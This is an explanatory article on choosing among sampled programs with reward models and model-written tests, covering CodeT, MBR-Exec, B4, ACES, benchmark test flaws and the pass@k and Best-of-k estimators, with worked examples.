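# Measuring how well reward models and tests choose among sampled programs

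## Sampling many programs and choosing one

Program selection, also known as reranking or best-of-N sampling, means having a language model write several programs for the same task and returning only one. The model draws each next piece of text at random from the likely continuations, so the same request can yield different programs, and often some work while others do not. A *candidate* is one of the sampled programs, and a *selector* is any procedure that picks one candidate. Researchers evaluate selectors on coding benchmarks, which are collections of programming tasks with tests. The results depend on the quality of those tests as well as on the selector.

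### Benchmark tasks and their tests

A benchmark task consists of a statement, which the model reads, and a set of tests, which it usually does not see. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark HumanEval. One of its tasks is to write a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The statement gives the function's name and a few worked examples, such as the list 5, 8, 7, 1, for which the function should return 12. Input-output pairs in the statement are called *example tests*, and a selector is allowed to use them. The benchmark's software runs the model's function on the hidden tests, each of which pairs an input with the correct output. A candidate passes only if it gets every test right, and there is no partial credit.

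Benchmarks run programs in this way because comparing their text with a reference solution works badly. Two programs can behave identically even if they have almost no lines in common. Chen and colleagues tried BLEU, a measure of textual overlap, on their samples and found that wrong programs often scored as high as correct ones.

HumanEval has 164 Python programming tasks, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen and colleagues had the tasks written by hand because the public code they used to train their models already contained solutions to many published problems. The tasks vary widely in difficulty. The study's model, Codex, passed with 90% of its samples when asked to add one to every element of a list, 17% on the odd-numbers task, and 0.5% when asked to decode a scrambled string.

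*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Crowd workers wrote its 974 short Python tasks, each with a description of about one sentence, a reference solution and three tests. Some descriptions were vague or inconsistent with their tests, so Austin and colleagues edited and checked 426 of the tasks by hand. MBPP's standard prompt shows the model all three tests later used to grade its program, a difference from HumanEval that matters for selection.

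Each benchmark also has an augmented version with many more tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced HumanEval+, which keeps the 164 tasks and raises the average number of tests per task from 9.6 (by the paper's count) to 764.1. MBPP+ extends MBPP the same way. The *base tests* are the original benchmarks' tests, and the *plus tests* are the larger suites. Both benchmarks are old and easy by current standards. In 2023, GPT-4 already passed the base tests on 88.4% of HumanEval tasks with a single program per task. The benchmarks are still useful for studying selectors because the same programs can be run on both a weak and a strong set of tests.

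### Why someone has to choose

Sampling more programs makes it much more likely that at least one is good. A version of Codex that Chen and colleagues had trained further on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval tasks with one sample per task. With 100 samples per task, at least one program passed on 77.5% of the tasks. Good programs can still be rare among the samples. When Austin and colleagues drew 80 samples per task on MBPP, the largest model in one set-up produced a passing program for 58.4% of the tasks, but only 16.8% of all its samples passed. On many of the solved tasks, only one or two of the 80 programs passed.

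On a benchmark, the hidden tests can identify those few programs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k candidates passes, and no selector can exceed it. Outside a benchmark, there are usually no hidden tests. Chen and colleagues give the example of an autocomplete tool, which should offer a single completion when the programmer has typed a few lines and no tests exist yet. Sometimes a person makes the choice. OpenAI's later coding agent, also called Codex, has a "Best of N" feature that produces several responses to one request, and OpenAI advises users to compare them and pick the best. Users must then read every version, which an automatic selector is meant to spare them.

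One automatic rule that takes very little compute is to choose the candidate to which the model assigned the highest mean log-probability per token. With this rule, the further-trained Codex solved 44.5% of HumanEval problems from 100 samples each, compared with 37.7% from a single sample. This is still 33 points below the rate it would reach if the best of the 100 samples were always chosen, and better selectors try to close that gap.

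### Two kinds of selector

One kind of selector reads the program without running it. A *reward model* is a trained network that takes the task and a program as text and returns a score, and the selector picks the candidate with the highest score. The network has learned from examples what correct programs or typical errors tend to look like. This selector needs no test inputs and no safe environment for running unknown code. But a program can look right and still fail on an input that nobody would think of while reading it.

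The other kind runs every candidate and examines the outputs. It can't use the hidden tests, so a language model usually writes the tests, and these *generated tests* can be wrong. The simplest selectors choose the candidate that passes the most generated tests. Each test needs a correct expected output as well as an input, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* that on hard problems, finding that output can be as difficult as solving the task. Some selectors therefore generate only inputs and compare the candidates' outputs with one another.

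Systems in use can combine the two approaches. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* describes how the company got its "high compute" scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The system made several attempts at each issue in parallel and discarded those that broke the project's visible tests. An internal scoring model then picked one of the rest. This procedure raised Claude Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. The benchmark's hidden tests were used only to grade the chosen attempt. The announcement gives one score per model for the whole procedure, so readers can't tell how much of the gain of about seven points came from the scoring model and how much from discarding attempts.

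### Selection tests, judging tests and correctness

The tests that a selector uses to choose a program serve a different purpose from *judging tests*, which decide afterward whether the chosen program counts as correct. Anthropic's procedure used the visible project tests to help select a program and the hidden ones to judge it. Correctness is a stricter standard than passing either set. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) uses a common definition, in which a candidate is correct if it agrees with a trusted reference solution on all valid inputs, meaning every input that the task allows. Most tasks have far too many valid inputs to try, so a finite test suite, whether used for selecting or judging, can only sample them.

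The tests that a selector generates are also limited because they are based only on the task statement. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, model the statement as a lossy compression of what its author intended. They distinguish between the test suite that a language model writes using the statement and a "true" suite that would capture the author's intention. Where the statement is ambiguous, running programs on the model's own tests cannot recover what was left out. A selector's tests can therefore reflect a sensible reading of the task and still disagree with the judging tests.

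Incorrect programs can also pass the tests used to judge them, as an example from Ma and colleagues shows. The task is to repeatedly remove neighbouring pairs of numbers from a list, scoring the difference within each pair, and to find the highest possible total. Two candidate programs passed the benchmark's whole test suite, but on the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one returned 159 and the other 167. The program that returned 167 was wrong because it had paired numbers that were never neighbours.

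A *false positive* is a wrong program that passes a test suite, and a *false negative* is a correct program that the suite rejects. Both terms are relative to a suite, so the same program can be a false positive for the base tests but fail the plus tests. Liu and colleagues found such a program for a HumanEval task that asks for the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted the elements and then turned them into a set, a Python data type that does not keep its contents in order. The elements happened to come out sorted on the base inputs, but not on an added test with the numbers 6, 8 and 1 in both lists.

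MBPP has only three tests per task, so cruder programs can pass. One task asks whether a number is a Woodall number, a member of the sequence 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383, ... Only one of its tests uses a Woodall number, 383, and the model of Austin and colleagues wrote a function that returns true only for 383. Another task asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a letter from a string. No test string contains the letter more than twice, and every program the model sampled deleted all occurrences. To measure how common such false solutions were, Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 tasks. The model had solved 33 of them by the original tests and 29 by the harder ones, so about 12% of the apparent solutions were not real. That estimate rests on a difference of four tasks. It also counts a task as solved if any sample passes. A selector chooses among individual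 programs, and the estimate does not give the share of those that were false positives.

False negatives usually come from tests that are stricter than the problem statement. Some of the original MBPP tests required exact equality between decimal numbers, or a particular list order when order did not matter. Faulty reference solutions can also cause false negatives. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. The one for checking dates is missing a pair of brackets, so it rejects the 31st of every month. None of the base tests triggers this error, but new tests with expected outputs generated from this solution could have failed every correct program.

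False negatives are a serious problem in larger benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a valid repair that uses any other name fails. The share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is presumably lower, because bad tests are likely to be more common among tasks that a strong model finds hard. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some of its tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete repairs could pass.

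The effects of false negatives and false positives depend on whether the tests are used to select a program or to judge the selection. A false negative in the selection tests can eliminate a correct candidate, perhaps the only one. In the judging tests, a false negative lowers the score of a selector that chose well, and a false positive gives credit for a bad choice. If the same suite is used for both, the result cannot reveal its false positives, because any program that passes during selection also passes during judging. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, could detect these errors only because they filtered programs with the base tests and graded them with the plus tests, and they still had to assume that a program that passes the plus tests is correct.

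Correctness in this sense is also narrower than usefulness. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, after an adjustment for how often they rejected human-written changes that had already been accepted. Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the issue or broke other code, which makes them false positives. Others worked but were badly written, which tests of inputs and outputs can't detect.

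### Ten candidates for one task

In an invented example, a model writes ten candidate programs for one task. Four are correct (C). Two pass the base tests but fail the plus tests (F), like ChatGPT's program for finding the common elements of two lists. The other four fail the base tests (X).

| Type | Number of candidates | Base tests | Plus tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | pass | pass |
| F | 2 | pass | fail |
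| X | 4 | fail | fail |

Four of the ten candidates are Cs, so a random pick is right 40% of the time by the plus tests. Both Cs and Fs pass the base tests, so by those tests six of the ten are good and a random pick is right 60% of the time. A selector that chooses an F likewise gets full credit from the base tests and none from the plus tests. Any measure of how much better a selector's choice is than a program picked without it must therefore specify which tests decide correctness.

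## How reward models and generated tests score a program

Reward models and test-based selectors make different mistakes, most of which follow from the way each kind of selector computes its score.

### Training a reward model on pairs of programs

A reward model for code is usually a language model whose last step produces a score instead of probabilities for the next token. The reward model in *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes as input a task x followed by a candidate program y, and a linear layer turns its internal state after the last token into a single number, R(x, y). The selector returns the candidate with the highest score.

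Nobody knows what number a given program ought to receive, so the training uses comparisons. Each training example consists of a task x, a better program y⁺ and a worse program y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that y⁺ is the better program:

P(y⁺ is better) = σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

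The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

If both programs get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the better program leads by 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the worse program leads by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all pairs, which pushes the scores of better programs above those of worse ones.

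The loss depends only on score differences between programs for the same task. Adding 10 to the score of every candidate for a task would not change the loss, so a score of 3 has no fixed meaning, and there is no reason to expect scores to be comparable across tasks. The selector returns its highest-scoring candidate even when every candidate is wrong.

AceCoder uses tests to decide which program in a training pair is better. Zeng and colleagues started with 124,006 Python questions from public datasets. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in a more structured form and wrote about 20 tests for it, working out the expected outputs without a reference solution. Because many of these tests were wrong, the researchers had a stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write one program per question and deleted every test that this program failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than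 five remaining tests, which left 87,149 questions with an average of 15.87 tests each.

The researchers then sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which they later trained as a reward model, and ran them on the tests. They kept a pair of programs if the better one passed more than 80% of the tests and beat the other by more than 40 percentage points. The worse program also had to pass at least one test, because many programs that passed none had only a small syntax error or lacked a package. With 16 tests, programs that pass 14 and 7 form a valid pair, but programs that pass 16 and 10 are too close. About 300,000 pairs from 46,618 questions met these conditions. Training on them took 24 hours on eight A100 processors. On most of the benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues tried, the programs that the resulting reward model chose did better than single sampled programs.

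A reward model trained this way therefore inherits the gaps in the tests behind its training data. For example, the program that finds the common elements of two lists but returns them in the order of a Python set passes all 16 tests if none of them reveals the wrong order. It can then enter the data as the better program of a pair, and training raises its score. The filtering step can also add errors. If the 32B model misreads a question, its program fails the correct tests. The researchers then delete those tests and keep any wrong ones that fit the misreading.

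The 40-point margin also means that every losing program in the data fails more than 40% of the tests, since no program can pass more than 100%. A program that passes 15 of 16 tests can appear only as the winner. The data therefore contain no example for the reward model in which a nearly correct program loses to a correct one, although a selector often has to choose between two such programs.

### Counting passed tests and comparing behaviour

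Test-based selectors start with a table with one row per candidate program and one column per test, where each entry records a pass or a fail. *CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced CodeT, a method in which the model that writes the programs also writes the tests. Its prompt contains the task statement, an empty function, a comment about checking the function's correctness, and the word `assert`, which begins a Python test. The model completes the line with an input and an expected output. For each HumanEval task, the researchers sampled 100 completions and kept up to five valid tests from each, for a maximum of 500. They removed the example tests from the task statements so that the model could not copy them.

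Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, call the simplest rule, counting passed tests, majority voting. Their method, CodeRM, sets rᵢⱼ to 1 if candidate i passes test j and 0 otherwise, and returns the candidate with the largest sum rᵢ₁ + rᵢ₂ + … + rᵢₘ over the M tests. A "unit test" in CodeRM is a set of several input-output cases, and a candidate must pass all of them to get the point, so one wrong case can make every correct candidate fail the test.

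Scoring a program by the number of tests it passes is still common. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* analyses a selector that writes the same number of tests for each candidate program, given that candidate as input. The selector then pools all the tests and counts how many each program passes.

A small example shows how wrong tests can mislead the count. The task, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate CodeT, is to return the square of a number. Suppose that a model has written four programs and five tests:

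| Program | f(0) = 0 | f(1) = 1 | f(2) = 4 | f(1) = 2 | f(3) = 6 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `a * a` | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| B: `a ** 2` | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| C: `a * 2` | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | 4 |
| D: `a` | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | 2 |

Programs A and B are correct. The last two tests are wrong because they check for double the number instead of its square. Program C also doubles the number, so it passes both and has the highest count, with four tests passed. The correct test f(2) = 4 doesn't distinguish C from A and B, because 2 squared and 2 doubled are both 4.

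CodeT also counts how many programs behave alike. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. Here A and B form a group with a score of 2 × 3 = 6. Program C scores 1 × 4 = 4 and D scores 1 × 2 = 2, so CodeT returns A or B. The method assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs vary so much that two rarely agree by chance.

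In their experiments, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the square root of the number of programs, because they considered the number of tests passed stronger evidence than the number of programs that agree. With this change, A and B still win, but only by about 4.24 to 4.

The method MBR-Exec, from Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, does without expected outputs. (MBR stands for minimum Bayes risk, a rule for choosing the option with the smallest expected error.) It runs all candidates on the same inputs and compares what they return. For two programs p and q, the loss is

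ℓ(p, q) = 0 if p and q return the same output on every input, and 1 otherwise.

The selector adds up each candidate's losses against all the others and returns the candidate with the smallest total. A program that crashes matches no other program. If several candidates tie, the selector returns the one to which the model assigned the highest likelihood.

The tests in the example contain the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. A and B return 0, 1, 4, 9, while C returns 0, 2, 4, 6 and D returns 0, 1, 2, 3. A and B each disagree with two other programs, and C and D each disagree with three, so MBR-Exec also picks A or B. The method ignores the expected outputs, so the wrong ones don't affect its choice, but the inputs do. If 2 were the only input, A, B and C would all return 4 and tie. In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues ran each program on only one input per MBPP task.

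Liu, Xue and colleagues, in *Dynamic-Static Synergistic Selection Method for Candidate Code Solutions with Generated Test Cases*, also keep only the inputs of the generated tests, but they give more weight to agreement with the outputs of programs that score well on a style checker and have a simple structure. On HumanEval, with about 200 programs per task from GPT-3.5-Turbo, their method picked a passing program for 81.7% of the tasks. Without the style and structure scores, it did so for 79.9%. Without the comparison of outputs, the figure was 68.3%, about the same as random choice, so comparing outputs accounted for nearly all of the gain.

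Agreement among programs is useful only if the correct ones agree more than the wrong ones. Suppose the model in the squaring example had written a second doubling program. CodeT would then score the doubling group 2 × 4 = 8 and rank it above the squaring group, which scores 6. Under MBR-Exec, the squaring and doubling programs would tie with three disagreements each. With a third doubling program, MBR-Exec would also choose doubling.

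Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested how much each part of CodeT's score contributes on HumanEval. In the table below, Codex-cushman and Codex-davinci stand for code-cushman-001 and code-davinci-002, a weaker and a stronger version of Codex. The first row gives the result for a single program per task, generated by always choosing the most likely next token.

| Selection rule | Codex-cushman | Codex-davinci |
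|---|---|---|
| No selection | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Number of tests passed | 29.9% | 58.4% |
| Number of programs in the group | 41.2% | 55.9% |
| CodeT (both) | 44.5% | 65.8% |

Counting passed tests was worse than not selecting with the weaker model's tests, but gained 11 points with the stronger model's. The combination was best for both models, though not on every task. In one HumanEval task, a function must report whether a bank account that starts at zero ever falls below zero. Six wrong programs, which only checked for any withdrawal, passed 255 generated tests, while 79 correct ones passed 248. Counting therefore ranks the wrong group first, whereas CodeT ranks the correct group first.

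CodeT's use of group size led it to choose a wrong program on a task that asks whether a string's length is prime. Twenty programs that wrongly accepted the length 1 passed 205 tests, while nine correct programs passed 222. CodeT chose from the larger group, although ranking by the number of tests passed alone would have placed the correct programs above it.

### Estimating which tests to trust

Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests is a rule of thumb, whereas *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) derives a score from a probability model. The model assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. Guessing that a particular group of programs is correct therefore implies that the tests it passes are correct and that all other tests and programs are wrong. The model assumes that wrong programs pass correct tests with one unknown probability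 and wrong tests with another. B4 calculates how well each guess fits the whole table of test results and picks the group with the best fit.

The calculation averages over the unknown probabilities, which leads to a product of four Beta functions, where B(p, q) is the integral of tᵖ⁻¹(1 − t)^(q−1) for t from 0 to 1:

score = B(n₁ + 1, m₁ − n₁ + 1) × B(n₀ + 1, m₀ − n₀ + β) × B(k + α, N − k + 1) × B(l + α, M − l + 1)

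N is the number of programs and M the number of tests, and k programs and l tests are correct under the guess. The table has m₁ entries for wrong programs on correct tests, of which n₁ are passes, and m₀ entries for wrong programs on wrong tests, of which n₀ are passes. The settings α and β express what the user expects before seeing the table. A large α favours guesses with many correct programs and tests, much as CodeT does. A large β penalises guesses in which wrong programs often pass wrong tests. Chen, Hong and colleagues found on HumanEval that this seldom happens, presumably because the program and the test would have to contain the same mistake.

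With both settings at 10, B4 gives the squaring programs in the four-program table a score of 5.9 × 10⁻¹², the doubling program 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ and program D 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. If doubling were right, the test f(1) = 1 would be wrong even though all three other programs pass it. This makes doubling implausible, and B4 chooses squaring by a much wider margin than CodeT does. A second doubling program would reverse the result here too, with scores of 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ for doubling and 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for squaring.

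On benchmark tasks where some but not all candidates were correct, three versions of B4 beat CodeT by an average of 6.1% to 7.5% in relative terms. For CodeLlama's programs on HumanEval, for example, the success rate on these tasks rose from 61.7% with CodeT to between 63.5% and 64.8% with B4. The average relative gain was 10.1% to 12.0% on tasks where fewer than half of the candidates were correct.

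Under the same probability model, the accuracy of counting tends to zero as wrong programs are added and the tests stay fixed, because one of the wrong programs eventually passes as many tests as the correct ones by luck. Adding correct tests makes counting more accurate. CodeT improves with more candidates if correct programs are common enough, but otherwise its chance of error tends to 100%. In simulations that follow the model's assumptions, Chen, Hong and colleagues saw counting get worse and CodeT get better as they added programs. Real candidates may depart from those assumptions, for instance because wrong programs with similar bugs tend to pass the same tests.

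Calculating B4's probabilities more exactly does not seem to help. B4 simplifies the calculation by treating each group as either wholly correct or wholly wrong. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, calculated the exact probability under B4's model that each candidate is correct. At the default settings, this changed none of the selections in 2,421 comparisons, and none in another 4,035 on data from a different source. Where B4 chooses badly at these settings, fixing it requires better tests or different assumptions.

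A refinement from 2026 gives each test its own weight. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, argue that a test's usefulness depends on how well it separates correct programs from wrong ones. A correct test that every program passes is useless for selection, while a wrong test can still help if correct programs pass it more often than wrong ones do. Their method sets one test aside and ranks the programs by the remaining tests. It then calculates how often a program that passes the held-out test ranks above one that fails it, counting ties as half. This share is called the AUC. In the simpler version, ACES-C, the weight of the test is

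weight = max(0, AUC − ½) × p(1 − p)

where p is the share of programs that pass the test. A test that contradicts the others gets a weight of zero. The selector then adds up the weights of the tests that each program passes. A second version, ACES-O, adjusts the weights repeatedly, so that a test excluded at the start can regain its influence.

The method needs tests that are helpful on average. In the squaring table, two tests favour the correct programs, two favour doubling to the same degree, and f(0) = 0 does not separate the programs. When ACES-C holds out f(1) = 1, the remaining tests rank program C first, but C is the only program that fails the held-out test. The AUC is therefore 0, and the method discards f(1) = 1 even though it is correct. The other three tests that separate the programs get equal weights, and the method selects C. Five tests are far fewer than the method is meant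 for, but the same failure can happen with hundreds of tests if most of those that separate the programs are wrong in the same way.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods on about 200 programs and 500 tests per task, all from GPT-3.5-Turbo. On HumanEval+, ACES-O picked a program that passed the plus tests for 74.4% of the tasks, compared with 69.5% for counting and 67.9% for CodeT. On MBPP, ACES-O picked a correct program for 72.4% of the tasks, CodeT for 71.9% and counting for 68.6%. ACES-O's advantage over counting on MBPP came mostly from 89 tasks that had a mix of helpful and misleading tests. ACES-O solved 52 of these, while counting solved 35. No method solved more than one of the 14 tasks where misleading tests dominated.

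### Near misses, ties and shared misreadings

Reward models have trouble with programs that are almost right in appearance. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) used the Bradley-Terry loss to train reward models with 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters on pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect. They then sampled 128 programs per task and looked for bugs in incorrect programs that the reward model ranked in its top 16.

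One such bug is using `/` instead of `//`. In Python, `7 / 2` gives 3.5 and `7 // 2` gives 3, so the mistake can break a program that needs a whole number. It had little effect on the reward model's ranking. On CodeContests, a benchmark of competition problems, 2.9% of all candidates contained this pattern, compared with 3.4% of those ranked in the top 16. On HumanEval and MBPP together, the shares were 3.8% and 3.3%.

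Another pattern is removing items from a list while looping over it, which makes Python skip elements. A loop meant to delete the even numbers from 2, 2, 3 this way leaves 2, 3. This pattern appeared in 1.3% of all CodeContests candidates and 2.1% of the top 16. Orlanski and colleagues also report that three bug patterns were 20 to 46 times as common in overrated programs as in correct ones. That comparison is weaker evidence about the ranking, because code that breaks programs will be rare among correct programs however the reward model ranks them.

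These errors probably occur because a program with a one-character bug is nearly identical in text to a correct one, and the network gives similar texts similar scores. AceCoder's wide margins between better and worse programs may worsen the problem, but they can't be its only cause, because Orlanski and colleagues found it without using such margins.

Orlanski and colleagues also checked where the wrong programs ranked. Programs with syntax errors had an average rank of 96.7 out of 128, so the reward model placed most of them near the bottom. Programs that failed a few tests had an average rank of 65.3, about 31 places higher, and the researchers conclude that the reward model ranked them too high by that amount. This probably overstates the error. On CodeContests, ten tests removed at least 90% of the candidates, and the average rank of such a large group has to be near the middle. Even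 if the ranking were perfect, with the correct tenth of the programs first, the rest would have an average rank of about 71. The shares of buggy programs in the top 16 are better evidence of a weakness.

Test-based selectors catch many of these bugs with a single run, but they often produce ties. The number of tests passed out of ten can take only 11 values, whereas a reward model seldom gives two different programs the same score. In CodeT's experiments with the weaker Codex model on HumanEval, the 100 candidates for a task fell into about 27 groups on average, and the top group contained about ten programs. A tie is harmless if all the tied programs are correct, but if some have a bug that no test reveals, the selector has to pick at random or use another rule, such as the likelihood the model gave each program.

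Such bugs can survive in code that the tests never run. Liu, Xue and colleagues found that model-written tests for HumanEval ran about 86% of the lines in the candidates but only about 62% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take at an if statement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that the Codex models' tests ran over 97% of branches, but they measured this on the benchmark's short reference solutions.

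Older models very often wrote tests with wrong expected outputs. For the five models that Liu, Xue and colleagues examined, only 33% to 49% of the tests were fully correct. Such errors can make counting worse than picking at random. On HumanEval tasks with both correct and wrong candidates, Chen, Hong and colleagues found that counting chose a correct program 28.6% of the time with CodeGen, compared with 32.5% for random choice. With Codex, counting reached 57.8% and random choice 39.2%. Tests from a stronger model can improve selection among a weaker model's programs. When CodeT used tests from the stronger Codex to select among CodeGen's programs, its success rate on HumanEval rose from 36.7% to 47.7%.

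Misreadings are harder to correct when programs and tests share them, because the wrong programs then pass the wrong tests. One HumanEval task asks for a list in ascending or descending order, depending on whether "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd or even. The phrase means the sum of the first and last values, but some programs added up the whole list. Four such programs passed 138 generated tests, and three correct programs passed 158. CodeT ranked the wrong group first, with a score of 4 × 138 = 552 against 3 × 158 = 474. The wrong group also wins narrowly when the score uses the square root of the number of programs.

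On 53 HumanEval tasks, the weaker Codex model produced a correct program, but CodeT did not rank that program's group first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attributed about 20% of these failures to ambiguous statements, untested special cases and missing import lines, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the task. Sampling more programs and tests from the same model will not necessarily fix these misunderstandings, because the new samples can repeat them.

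### Filtering with tests before ranking

Running a program exposes many of the small bugs that a reward model misses, and a reward model can choose among programs that tie on the tests. A hybrid selector first discards every candidate that fails a small set of tests and then ranks the survivors with the reward model. Anthropic's procedure for SWE-bench Verified had the same basic structure.

Orlanski and colleagues measured each step's effect on 128 programs per task, sampled from a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the chance that the program picked from 64 random candidates is correct. The results are for the reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. The "most frequent program" is the surviving program that Qwen2.5-Coder sampled most often, counted after standardising the code's layout.

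| Selector | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 6.3% | 81.4% | 69.7% |
| Ten tests, then most frequent program | 17.1% | 92.5% | 86.1% |
| Ten tests, then reward model | 18.1% | 90.1% | 86.6% |
| All tests | 20.7% | 96.0% | 90.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the filter. Once it had removed the failing programs, the reward model did about one point better than the frequency rule on CodeContests, half a point better on MBPP and more than two points worse on HumanEval. It was more useful for programs from a larger model with 14 billion parameters, where it raised the CodeContests result from 25.8% to 28.1%. Checking only for syntax errors had little effect because it removed just 1.3% of the candidates on average.

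Filtering also saves time because the reward model has fewer programs to score. On CodeContests, the hybrid processed 66 programs per second, compared with about 23 for the reward model alone and 3 for running all the tests. These speeds depend on the hardware and on how long the tests take, and a slow test environment could remove much of the hybrid's advantage.

The filter in this experiment used the first ten of the benchmark's own tests, whose expected outputs are much more reliable than those of generated tests. A strict filter can remove correct programs when some of its tests are wrong. In the squaring example, filtering with f(1) = 2 would remove both correct programs and leave only the doubling program, so no reward model could then choose a correct one.

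## Measuring the gain from selection

The gain from a selector is the accuracy of the programs it picks minus the accuracy of programs chosen without it. Both accuracies depend on which programs the model happens to write, so evaluators sample a large pool of programs for each task, run the judging tests on all of them, and calculate what the accuracies would be on average if the selector received only some of the pool. In the formulas below, n is the number of programs in the pool, c the number that pass the judging tests, and k the number the selector receives. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so C(10, 3) = 120.

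### Pass@k

The most direct way to measure pass@k is to sample k programs per task and count the tasks on which at least one passes. Each task then contributes either 0 or 1, and a second attempt might give the opposite result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues got steadier figures by sampling 200 programs per task, for values of k up to 100, and averaging over every possible draw of k programs from the 200. A draw fails only if all k programs come from the n − c wrong ones, so

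pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

A benchmark's pass@k is the mean of this value over its tasks. In the invented example, four of the ten candidates pass the plus tests, so pass@3 is 1 − C(6, 3) / C(10, 3) = 1 − 20/120 = 0.833. Six pass the base tests, so pass@3 on those tests is 1 − 4/120 = 0.967.

*Top Pass* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the variance of a single draw from a fixed pool as q(1 − q), where q is pass@k. With q = 0.833, the standard deviation on one task is 0.37. The pass@k formula removes this source of error because it covers all 120 possible draws. Error from the pool itself remains, since another ten programs might include three or five correct ones, but a larger pool reduces it.

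Chen, Tworek and colleagues showed that calculating 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ from the pass rate c/n gives a biased estimate, which is too low on average. In the example it gives 0.784 instead of 0.833. This formula treats the k programs as if each went back into the pool before the next draw, so the same wrong program can be drawn several times. Chen and colleagues also warn against calculating the large binomial numbers directly, since C(200, 100) has 59 digits. The ratio C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) equals the product of (1 − k/j) for every j from n − c + 1 to n, which a computer can multiply without trouble.

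### Best-of-k accuracy

Pass@k gives the result of a perfect selector. To measure a real selector, the usual procedure, as Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues describe it in *V-STaR* (2024), is to sample k solutions, pick the one with the highest score, and average over several repetitions. They found that this took a lot of computation and gave highly variable results, so they proposed calculating an exact average over one fixed pool instead. *V-STaR* trains a model together with a verifier that ranks its solutions. Its evaluation calculated Best-of-64 accuracy from pools of 128 solutions. An appendix to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had already given the same estimator with a short derivation.

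The calculation starts by sorting the pool from the highest score to the lowest and numbering the programs from i = 0. Program i is the selector's pick if it is in the draw and the other k − 1 programs all come from the n − i − 1 programs ranked below it. This happens in C(n − i − 1, k − 1) draws. Adding up these numbers for the correct programs and dividing by the number of possible draws gives

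Best-of-k = [sum over correct programs i of C(n − i − 1, k − 1)] / C(n, k)

Suppose that a reward model ranks the ten candidates in the order F C C X C F X C X X, where C is correct, F passes only the base tests and X fails both suites. With k = 3, the draws divide up as follows:

| Position i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | F | C | C | X | C | F | X | C | X | X |
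| Draws in which it is the pick | 36 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One of the four C programs is picked in 28 + 21 + 10 + 1 = 60 of the 120 draws, so Best-of-3 accuracy by the plus tests is 0.50. The base tests also accept the two F programs, which are picked in another 42 draws, so accuracy by the base tests is 0.85. A single draw of three would score this task as either 0 or 1, with equal probability under the plus tests. The formula uses only the ten scores and test results that the evaluator already has.

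If a selector ranked all correct programs first, its Best-of-k accuracy would equal pass@k. With k = 1 there is nothing to choose from, so the formula gives the average pass rate c/n.

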